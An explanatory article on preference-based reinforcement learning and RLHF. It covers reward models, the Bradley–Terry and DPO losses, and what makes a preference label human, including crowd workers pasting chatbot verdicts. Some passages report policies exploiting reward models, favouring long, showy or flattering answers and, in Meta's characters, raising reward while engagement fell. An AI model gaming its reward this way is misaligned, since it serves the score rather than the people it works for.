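# What counts as human feedback in preference-based reinforcement learning

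## How comparisons become a reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains AI systems on judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and the designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each action a number the system tries to maximise. This works for a game with a score. But nobody knows how to write such a rule for a household robot, or for a chatbot that should be helpful without being rude, and a slightly wrong rule often produces behaviour that earns the reward without accomplishing the task. Comparing is easier, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could neither define a good answer nor write one.

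*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The more familiar name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came later. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, but the survey reserves RLHF for a wider family of methods that also includes learning from ratings, corrections and advice. The technique became famous through chatbots, whose developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

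The newer name, "reinforcement learning from human feedback", implies that the judgements come from people. A person may give them during training, but they may also come from a file of earlier judgements, a short program or another language model. Whether all of these count as human feedback depends on what a judgement is in this kind of training and how it is used afterwards.

### One question, two answers

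*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A advises a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date. Answer B advises the student to blame a lack of time and adds that professors "have to deal with it".

The chatbot is the *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation. Here the situation is the student's question. The policy gives every possible answer some probability and builds each answer one word or word fragment at a time. Training changes those probabilities. The question and its two answers together are a *comparison*. Whoever or whatever chooses between the answers is the *labeller*, and the recorded choice, "A over B", is the *preference label*.

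A label records which of two answers a labeller preferred, but not why, and usually not by how much. Some projects let labellers mark their preference on an eight-point scale but reduce the mark to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the labeller compared it with only one alternative, which may also have been wrong.

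The *reward* of an answer is a number that represents how good it is as a reply to a given question. Nobody observes this number, so engineers infer it from labellers' choices, assuming that labellers choose roughly as if each answer had one. They do this by training a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single score. It is commonly built from a copy of a language model, with the last layer, which would pick the next word, replaced by one that outputs a number. The reward model is useful because, after training on some thousands of labels, it can score answers that nobody has compared.

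### From verdicts to numbers

The link between rewards and verdicts is almost always the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers. The chance that the labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the polite answer has a reward of 1.2 and the curt one 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 labellers in 100 will choose the polite answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins.

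One way to arrive at the formula is to imagine a labeller who perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking A is exactly σ of the difference. The model therefore has inconsistency built in, and real labellers supply plenty of it. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (The match with the figure above is a coincidence. Two people who each choose A with probability 0.73 agree on only about 61% of occasions; if every pair had the same reward gap, 73% agreement would need a gap of about 1.6.)

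The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2, so the labels cannot be used to tell whether an answer is good in any absolute sense. Ouyang's team had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted the rewards so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the verdicts on file look as probable as possible. For each label the training program computes a loss, a penalty that the adjustment tries to shrink:

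loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If the reward model scores the polite answer 1.2 and the curt one 0.2, the loss is about 0.31 when the label favours the polite answer and about 1.31 when it favours the curt one. Training on a label raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's. The effect is stronger when the label is unexpected, with a gradient on each score of about 0.73 in size if the curt answer wins and 0.27 if the polite one does. Over many labels, these effects balance when the predicted frequencies match the recorded ones. If 73 labels in 100 favour the polite answer, the gap between the scores settles very close to 1.

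The 73 labels might come from people who all lean the same way but sometimes waver, or from a divided group in which 73 people always want politeness and 27 always want bluntness. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affected the verdict but is missing from the training data, such as which person gave it. The paper proves that standard preference learning settles such differences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many rivals they beat, added up over all voters. Labellers are therefore in effect voters, and one who understood this would have a reason to vote tactically.

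The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, so someone who ranks A above B and B above C will probably rank A above C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists transitivity as one of the model's two main assumptions, along with the assumption that only reward differences matter, and notes that both are violated in practice. Developers use the model anyway because it is simple and gives the optimiser a single number to maximise.

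### The training loop

A reward model does not change the chatbot by itself. The full procedure is a four-step loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set it out for game-playing and simulated robots before anyone applied it to chatbots at scale.

1. Acting: the policy produces behaviour, here several answers to each of many questions.
2. Comparing: a labeller sees pairs of these and gives verdicts.
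3. Fitting: the reward model adjusts to all the verdicts gathered so far.
4. Optimising: a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its behaviour scores higher with the reward model.

The improved policy then acts again, and its new behaviour provides new pairs to compare. In the 2017 design, these steps ran in parallel, so the policy never had to pause for human comparisons.

Optimising needs a restraint. The reward model is reliable only near the answers it learned from, and a policy that searches hard for high scores will find answers that the reward model overrates, such as long, repetitive or showy ones. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the chatbot as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

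average reward − β × (distance from the reference model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets how strict the restraint is.

For chatbots, the loop of comparing, fitting and optimising often runs slowly. Ouyang's team could repeat it as often as they liked, but most of their comparisons came from earlier versions of the model, which had learned only by imitating written examples. Labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The optimising step then used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model alone scored the policy's answers.

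### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes from labels to policy in one step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact mathematical solution to the restrained problem above. Under the best policy, the probability of each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. This solution can't practically be computed as it stands, because the rescaling constant is a sum over every possible answer to the question.

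Their step was to turn the solution round. If the reward determines the best policy, then the policy also determines the reward:

r(answer) = β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability) + a constant for that question.

The awkward sum now sits inside the constant. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same question, so the constant cancels. What remains is the same loss as before, with the two log-ratios in place of the two rewards:

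loss = −log σ(β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)]),

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. In the running example, a reward gap of 1 with β = 1 means that training should raise the odds of the polite answer against the curt one by a factor of about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which shows how far a loose restraint lets the policy move.

Each DPO update makes the winning answer more probable and the losing answer less so, and it changes the policy most on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. This weighting appears to matter, because Rafailov's team found that the language model could degenerate without it. In their tests, DPO did at least as well as the standard reinforcement learning method, which is a longer procedure. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference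 about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard method.

DPO also breaks the loop of acting and comparing. Both happen once, before training, and possibly with a different model. The policy does not need to write anything during training, since the loss requires only its probabilities for answers already in the dataset. In the standard recipe, the reference model writes the answers that people compare. Rafailov and his co-authors note, however, that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering new ones. If the model that wrote the answers in such a dataset is unavailable, they first train a substitute reference model to imitate the winning answers. This reduces the mismatch with the original model but may not remove it.

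### What the formulas leave out

Both losses take a question, a winning answer and a losing answer as input. The input doesn't include who chose the winner or when. Rafailov's three experiments used the same loss function with labels from different sources. The first used a program that rates the sentiment of film reviews to pick the winner of each pair of texts. The second used human judgements that another team had collected earlier, on summaries from a similar but different model. The third used a public set of 170,000 conversations in which people had chosen between answers from a language model that Rafailov's team could not identify.

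Kaufmann and colleagues call the source of labels an "oracle", giving a human labeller as the example, and observe that many studies test new algorithms on simulated feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the standard model assumes the same probability formula for every verdict, whoever gives it. In that model, replacing people with an AI judge means substituting one probability for another. One variant distinguishes between labellers by multiplying the reward gap by a reliability factor for each, so that a gap of 1 yields 88% agreement with the reward order from a careful labeller (factor 2) and 62% from a careless one (factor 0.5). But this factor measures noise, so it applies equally well to a consistent program and a consistent person.

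So the origin of a label has to be established from outside the mathematics, and it can vary in three ways.

The labeller may be a person, a program or a model, and when people do the labelling, it matters who they are. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues say the model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly those labellers and the researchers, rather than any broader "human values".

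The behavior being compared may come from the current policy, or from an earlier or unrelated model. Practitioners call data *on-policy* when it comes from the model being trained, but they use the term loosely. According to Lambert, for preference data it often means only that the answers came from the same family of models.

A preference pair does not always come from a person directly comparing two answers. Ouyang's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at once, and the training program extracted every pair that the ranking implied, giving 6 labels from four answers and 36 from nine. Other datasets start from separate scores and pair the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower one, so a labeller may never have compared the two. Sometimes nobody judges quality at all. To teach a model to follow instructions, a developer can ask for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence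 starts with "g", ask again without that condition, and record the first poem as the winner.

Preference labels vary independently in whether a person gave them, whether they are older than the policy they train, and whether each pair was compared directly. When a contractor ranks nine answers, the labels come from a person, but they are derived from the ranking and are often older than the policy. An AI judge that reads both answers during training compares that pair directly, and the current policy wrote both answers, but no person has read either one.

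## What makes a preference label human

Kaufmann and colleagues limited their survey to methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". This leaves out systems whose designer supplies the goal while people only help them reach it faster, for example with hints. The survey also required the reward model to learn interactively during training, although people did not have to be present throughout and the policy did not have to wait for them.

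The criterion concerns where the goal comes from. It does not require anyone to have judged a particular pair, or even to have meant to give feedback. Kaufmann's team rated 13 earlier surveys against it and counted four as mainly about human-defined goals, including one that covers learning from brain signals. They also place implicit feedback, which people give through their behaviour without intending to judge anything, inside RLHF but outside preference-based reinforcement learning.

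"Human feedback" can also describe the form of a signal, regardless of who or what produces it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define six "human feedback types", including ratings, comparisons and corrections, and generate all six by computer from the known rewards of simulated robots and cars. In a comparison, the behaviour that earned more reward wins. They state that the feedback is simulated and call for studies with people.

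### Five definitions and a test

The possible definitions run roughly from strict to loose. A label is human if:

1. a person compared this pair during training (a *live label*, if the current policy produced the pair);
2. a person compared this pair at any time (which adds *stored labels*, verdicts that developers keep and reuse);
3. it comes from a model fitted to people's comparisons;
4. it matches what a person would say if asked;
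5. it follows from rules a person wrote.

A *derived label* is one that a model or rule computes for a pair that no person compared. Derived labels can count as human only under the last three definitions.

One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the label would have changed if the person had judged this pair differently. If not, the label carries no information about that person's view of the pair. The question must be about this specific pair because almost every label depends on some human decision, if only an engineer's decision to collect it, and a test that accepted any decision would count almost every label as human. The question must also be about the person who gave the verdict, at the time they gave it. If nobody judged the pair, the label fails the test.

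If a label counts as human only when a person compares the pair during training, live labels normally qualify, but most of InstructGPT's labels don't, because they compare answers from earlier versions of the model. It would be odd to say that the contractors who made those comparisons gave no human feedback. Accepting comparisons from any time would include their labels, but it would also include a label that says B because of a data-entry error when the person preferred A, since a person still compared the pair.

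Both definitions also handle pairs extracted from a ranking poorly, because the labeller may never have compared those two answers directly. The test handles them more sensibly, because if she had thought the lower-ranked answer was better, she would have ranked the two the other way round and the label would have changed.

If labels from a fitted model count as human feedback, so does nearly everything in standard training, since the reward model scores every answer in the optimising step. Those scores depend on people collectively but hardly at all on any one verdict. In the earlier example, 73 labels in 100 favour the polite answer to the student. If one more of the 100 favoured it, the gap between the two scores would move from about 0.99 to 1.05, and 24 people would have to change sides for the curt answer to score higher. This calculation applies only to pairs that people have compared,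 since a new pair has no verdicts to change.

A model fitted to people's preferences can also predict those preferences poorly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One reward model was trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 and tested on a batch from that December. Chance would be 50%, and its predictions matched the annotators' choices 57.5% of the time when the conversations came from logs and 51.3% when the annotators had chatted with the characters themselves.

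Matching what a person would say is a standard of accuracy, and a coin toss between two answers meets it half the time. People do not always match their own earlier judgements. If someone picks the polite answer with probability 0.73 each time she sees a pair, a program that always picks the polite answer will match her next verdict 73% of the time, while her own previous verdict will match it only about 61% of the time. Defining human labels by this standard would therefore make the program's labels more human than hers. Accurate predictions of people's judgements may still be very useful, and Paul Christiano has proposed a way of training on them, but nobody can confirm a match without asking the person.

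The written-rules definition is too broad. A person writes the rules for scoring a video game, so ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-made reward function would count as learning from human feedback. AI judges that follow written principles are a harder case. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, gave AI judges the same guideline as its human annotators, except for the sentences about using language models and, for judges that could not browse, those about searching the web. If a human annotator working from the guideline changes her mind about a particular pair, she will give it a different label, but this has no effect on the AI judge's label.

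### Six hard cases

The definitions give conflicting results in cases that come up in practice.

| Case | Compared during training | Compared at any time | Fitted to comparisons | Matches a person | Follows written rules | Changed-judgement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker pastes in a chatbot's verdict | no | no | yes | depends | depends | no |
| Majority vote during training | yes | yes | no | depends | no | depends |
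| Old label, new model | no | yes | no | depends | no | yes |
| Label copied to a reworded pair | no | no | no | depends | yes | no |
| Thumbs-up turned into a pair | no | no | no | depends | yes | no |
| Continued chat turned into a pair | no | no | no | depends | yes | no |

Every entry in the "matches a person" column is "depends" because filling it in would require checking with the person. The last three cases count as human under the written-rules definition only because a developer wrote the rule that produces the preference label, such as "a liked answer beats an unrated one".

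### Verdicts pasted from a chatbot

Suppose a company pays a crowd worker to compare two answers. She copies both into a chatbot, asks which is better and submits its reply. The dataset then contains what looks like a human label, though no person compared the answers. The label fails the test because she would have submitted the same verdict whatever she thought of the answers. It still counts as human under the fitted-model definition if people's comparisons helped to train the chatbot. A worker who asks a chatbot to check a date, but reads both answers and makes up her own mind, still determines the label.

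Most measurements of how often workers use language models to do their tasks come from research surveys and similar online tasks, and the rates vary widely. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models when asked to summarise texts. The rate may be lower for preference labels, because chatbots are good at summarising and clicking one of two buttons takes less effort than writing a summary.

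For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025. They flagged 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific, which caters to researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Their evidence was mostly copying and pasting, plus respondents' own admissions, so they could not be sure about individuals. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were not independent people.

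In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of the flagged respondents answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, against 91% of the others, even though every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged respondents used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without paying attention. A preference label is also a multiple-choice answer, so some labels collected on a platform like this may reflect neither a person's judgement nor a chatbot's.

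Newer evidence about Prolific is more reassuring. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over the period. However, 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, so counting workers gives a much higher figure than counting submissions. The true rate might be higher than 1%, because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the team did not have. It might also be lower, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

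About half of the chatbot-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and slightly more than half involved subjective matters such as attitudes, preferences or evaluations. Just 21 workers were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions. Such concentration is a particular risk in preference labelling, where a small team may supply the entire dataset. For example, if InstructGPT's 40 contractors had done equal shares of the work, one who copied every verdict from a chatbot would have supplied about 2.5% of the labels.

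Crowd workers who use AI are difficult to catch. In the data that Sehgal and colleagues collected, researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks that explicitly banned AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, questioned 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed workers using language models. Their most common clues were suspicious speed and an AI-like writing style, but the second clue is missing when a worker gives a preference by clicking.

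*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that multiple contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do that work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that they had used it on evaluation tasks, and that internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors.

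### Votes, old labels and reworded pairs

When three annotators compare a pair and the majority verdict becomes the label, whether any one of them could have changed the label depends on how the vote split. If it split two to one, either member of the majority could have reversed the label by changing her mind, but the outvoted annotator could not. If all three agreed, none of them could have reversed it alone. Suppose each annotator independently prefers the polite answer with probability 0.73. Each then has the deciding vote when the other two disagree, which happens 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39%, of the time.

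Annotators as a group completely determine a majority label, even when it contradicts one of them. The label is human in the way that an election result is. In a task such as recognising what is in a photograph, the outvoted annotator has probably made a mistake. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labelling usually has no "true label", because annotators may legitimately want different things.

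Nie and colleagues tested whether training only on pairs whose annotators agreed would improve a reward model. Three annotators compared each pair. The team trained one model on only the unanimous pairs, another on every verdict, including contradictory ones, and a third on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, the models were right 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% of the time respectively, compared with 66.8% for an untrained baseline. Removing the disputed pairs barely affected accuracy, and it eliminated disagreement from the training data. The team cautions that engagement, the quality they studied, is subjective, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

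An old label reused for a new model still counts as human, because a person compared that exact pair of answers and a different verdict would have produced a different label. Only the definition that requires a comparison during training excludes it. The label can still be out of date, since the policy has changed and may no longer write anything like either answer, and the person may have changed their mind since recording it.

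Copying a label to a reworded pair is a form of data augmentation, which Kaufmann and colleagues list among the ways to get more out of existing preference data. Suppose a program paraphrases the two pieces of advice about the late assignment and gives the new pair the old label. If "apologise for the delay" becomes "mention the delay", the paraphrase drops the apology, which may have been the labeller's reason for choosing that answer. She might now prefer the other one, but the label would stay the same because nobody showed her the new pair. The copied label depends entirely on her judgement of the original pair and on someone's guess about which features of the answers mattered to her, and the original label did not record those features.

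### A thumbs-up, or just another message

Chatbot users also judge answers, though seldom in pairs. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment of a single answer. The user would presumably not have given it if she had disliked the answer, so it would pass a version of the test for single answers. But to turn the thumbs-up into a preference label, a developer has to pair the liked answer with another one, which the user may never have seen. If she hasn't seen it, her opinion of it cannot affect the label.

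Nie and colleagues also tried to learn from whether users kept chatting, although continuing a chat does not by itself express a judgment. They trained *user-signal models*, each of which uses a conversation and the latest answer to estimate how likely the user is to react in a certain way. The five reactions were sending another message within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment.

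To make these characters engaging, Meta relied more on trained annotators than on the behaviour of actual users. The annotators compared pairs of answers, and a reward model fitted to their choices supplied the main reward. The team preferred the annotators' comparisons because it could control their quality and make-up, whereas data from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

In a small study, predictions of thumbs-ups and of continued chatting did correlate strongly with the annotator-based reward. But the team concluded that user signals were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because a policy could exploit them in several ways:

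- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions.
- They tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
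- The models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the latest answer.

In each case the reaction can change while the user's opinion of the answer stays the same, which is the kind of failure the changed-judgement test is meant to detect. The team eventually kept two of the signals, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued chatting, and used them only as additional scores when choosing which sampled answers to train on.

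The annotators were not an ideal source either. Nie's team asked them to rank answers by how engaging they were, often in conversations that other people had held. Their labels pass the test, but they are partly guesses about what strangers would enjoy. The users, who know what they enjoy, did not compare the answers. The annotators' labels also did not prevent the policy from exploiting its reward. The reward model for user traffic scored the twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of cases, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in a live trial.

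### Learning from what users write next

The content of a user's next message usually reveals more than the fact that she sent one. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Excluding opening requests, users asked for something new in about 55% of messages. In another 36%, they asked the chatbot to try again and included some correction or clarification. They repeated the request unchanged in 7% and expressed satisfaction in fewer than 2%. Meta's characters serve a more social purpose, so their proportions may differ. Still, a model that counts every reply as positive feedback will mislabel many complaints.

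Jin and colleagues built preference pairs from these messages in two ways. When a user had asked for a correction, a language model revised the unsatisfactory answer, and the revision was labeled as preferred over the original. A reward model then filtered out revisions that scored lower than the original. When there was no correction, the language model generated 64 answers, and a reward model that was also given a summary of the user's past preferences picked the best and the worst.

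No user compared these pairs. A user who complained about an answer will probably prefer a version that addresses the complaint, but the label would be the same if the rewrite disappointed her too. The label is even less directly connected to her judgment because the team was training Llama, Meta's own model, and wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. They kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit them. The user therefore never saw the losing answer in the pair, and her complaint was about a different one.

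Labels can evidently be useful for training without being strictly human. The model trained on the reward model's choices achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

A further experiment, on mathematics, used simulated users. The team took 10,000 faulty solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect, and had a simulated user object, for example, that step 3 seemed to contain an error. Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Although the complaints are simulated, they are tied more closely to a human judgement than the pairs from real conversations are, because each complaint and the resulting pair exist only if the person who checked the solution found an error in it.

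It is also possible to do without labels altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The training program then adds the objection to the original prompt and has the same model recalculate how probable each word of its reply would have been. The training signal for each word is

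log(probability given the objection ÷ original probability).

If the objection lowers the probability of the unwanted word "water" from, say, 0.8 to 0.1, the signal is about −2.1, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the objection raises a word's probability, training makes that word more likely.

The team trained several models on 14,000 logged conversations, and most improved modestly. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

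This method involves no pair and no verdict, so the five definitions don't apply. We can still apply the test to the training signal. If the user had been content and written "thanks", the signal would have been different, so her reaction does influence the training. But the model infers which words she was objecting to, and if it infers wrongly, it trains on that error. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method optimises for the user's own hidden reward, but only under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model takes their messages into account.

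## Comparisons judged by people during training

Live labels are judgements that people make about the current policy's behaviour during training. They meet the strictest definition of human feedback, which makes them a natural candidate for the standard by which to judge every other kind. Their suitability depends on how training uses them and how much a quick judgement reveals about the person who makes it.

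Live feedback comes in two forms. In the older form, a trainer watches the system and reacts to each action as it happens, much as people train dogs. In the newer form, a person compares short clips of the system's behaviour while training runs on its own. Only the newer form produces comparisons, but work on the older form revealed two problems with live feedback: people react late, and what they praise depends on how well the learner has been doing.

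### Reacting to every action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Trainers watched a program play and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program fitted a model to these reactions and always took the action with the highest predicted approval. It ignored silence, because a silent trainer might be satisfied or have stopped paying attention.

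In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge each placement. Nine people trained it, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

Another task, Mountain Car, was too fast for this. A simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it acts about every 0.15 seconds. By the time the trainer presses a key, the car has already done something else. Knox and Stone therefore divided each key press among recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one. They assumed that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds, so an action that began less than 0.2 seconds before the key press gets no credit. For this task, they also assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are equally likely, so an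 action that falls entirely within this 0.4-second window gets 0.15 ÷ 0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model of the trainer with a neural network and widened the window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. With 15 minutes of feedback, the program learned to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images, often better than its trainers. It also stored the trainer's immediate reactions and trained on them repeatedly.

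Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this by asking people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour so that its first two runs were bad, passable or good, depending on the group, and its third was passable for everyone. Participants rated every step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third run averaged 9.8 among people who had seen bad runs, −18.3 among those who had seen passable ones and −10.8 among those who had seen good ones. The same step therefore tended to get positive or negative ratings depending on what the dog had done before.

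Reactions like these measure improvement more than quality. MacGlashan's team modelled them as the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage of an action is Q − V, where Q is the expected total future reward after taking action a in situation s, and V is the expected total if the policy behaves as usual. A mediocre action has a positive advantage under a bad policy and a negative one under a good policy. Even the best action has an advantage of zero once the policy always takes it, which fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

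Their algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), treats each reaction as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly. To allow for reaction time, it applies the feedback to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only three of the five and tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration, the team taught a TAMER robot to stay still by giving it many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove off, because one reward was less than the model predicted.

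*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* later extended COACH to Minecraft, where the system learned from raw pixels. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback follows the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

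If a person rates behavior "good" because it is better than what the policy was doing before, the rating becomes outdated as the policy improves. A comparison should stay valid longer because it records both of the clips being compared. Clip A can still be better than clip B long after the policy performs better than both.

### Comparing clips while training continues

A system that learns only from a trainer's reactions stops learning when the trainer stops watching. Christiano and colleagues considered this infeasible for Atari games, where a good policy may need thousands of hours of play. Their 2017 design needed people to compare only a small sample of the policy's behaviour. This saved human effort but required far more computation. Warnell and colleagues noted that it needed around 10 million simulated steps, whereas Deep TAMER needed a few thousand.

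The labeller saw two clips, each one to two seconds long, and could choose either one, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded pairs marked "can't tell". The clips were short so that people could judge them quickly, but single frames were much less useful for training the reward model. Shortening clips below a certain length saved no time, since labellers needed a moment to work out what was going on.

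Most of the labellers were contractors. They received a short description of the task and an instruction to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and those working on Atari games first played the game for five minutes. The program trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, and people compared the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This selection was meant to make each label more informative, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

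The team tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. The researchers withheld the true reward from the policy and blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward and with the same method using *scripted labels*, for which a program picked the clip with the higher true reward.

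On the robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. This was partly due to the instructions, which told labellers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. That preference guided training better than the small bonus for staying upright in the official reward.

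Results on the Atari games were more mixed. On most of them, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often matched a run with 40% fewer scripted labels. The team suggested that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace that left too many labels bunched around some stages of play. In the racing game Enduro, human labels beat training on the true score. An agent driving at random rarely passes another car and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also lists Breakout as a failure.

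Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little. One of the researchers labelled the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks.

In the Atari runs, people saw only about 0.55% of the policy's training steps. They compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which contain 275,000 of the 50 million steps. Christiano and colleagues give the share as less than 1% in the paper and about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version.

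The best-known result is a backflip, a task with no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. Each comparison used two 1.5-second clips, so the labeller watched at most 45 minutes of that experience, or about 1%. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, but it produced a less elegant flip.

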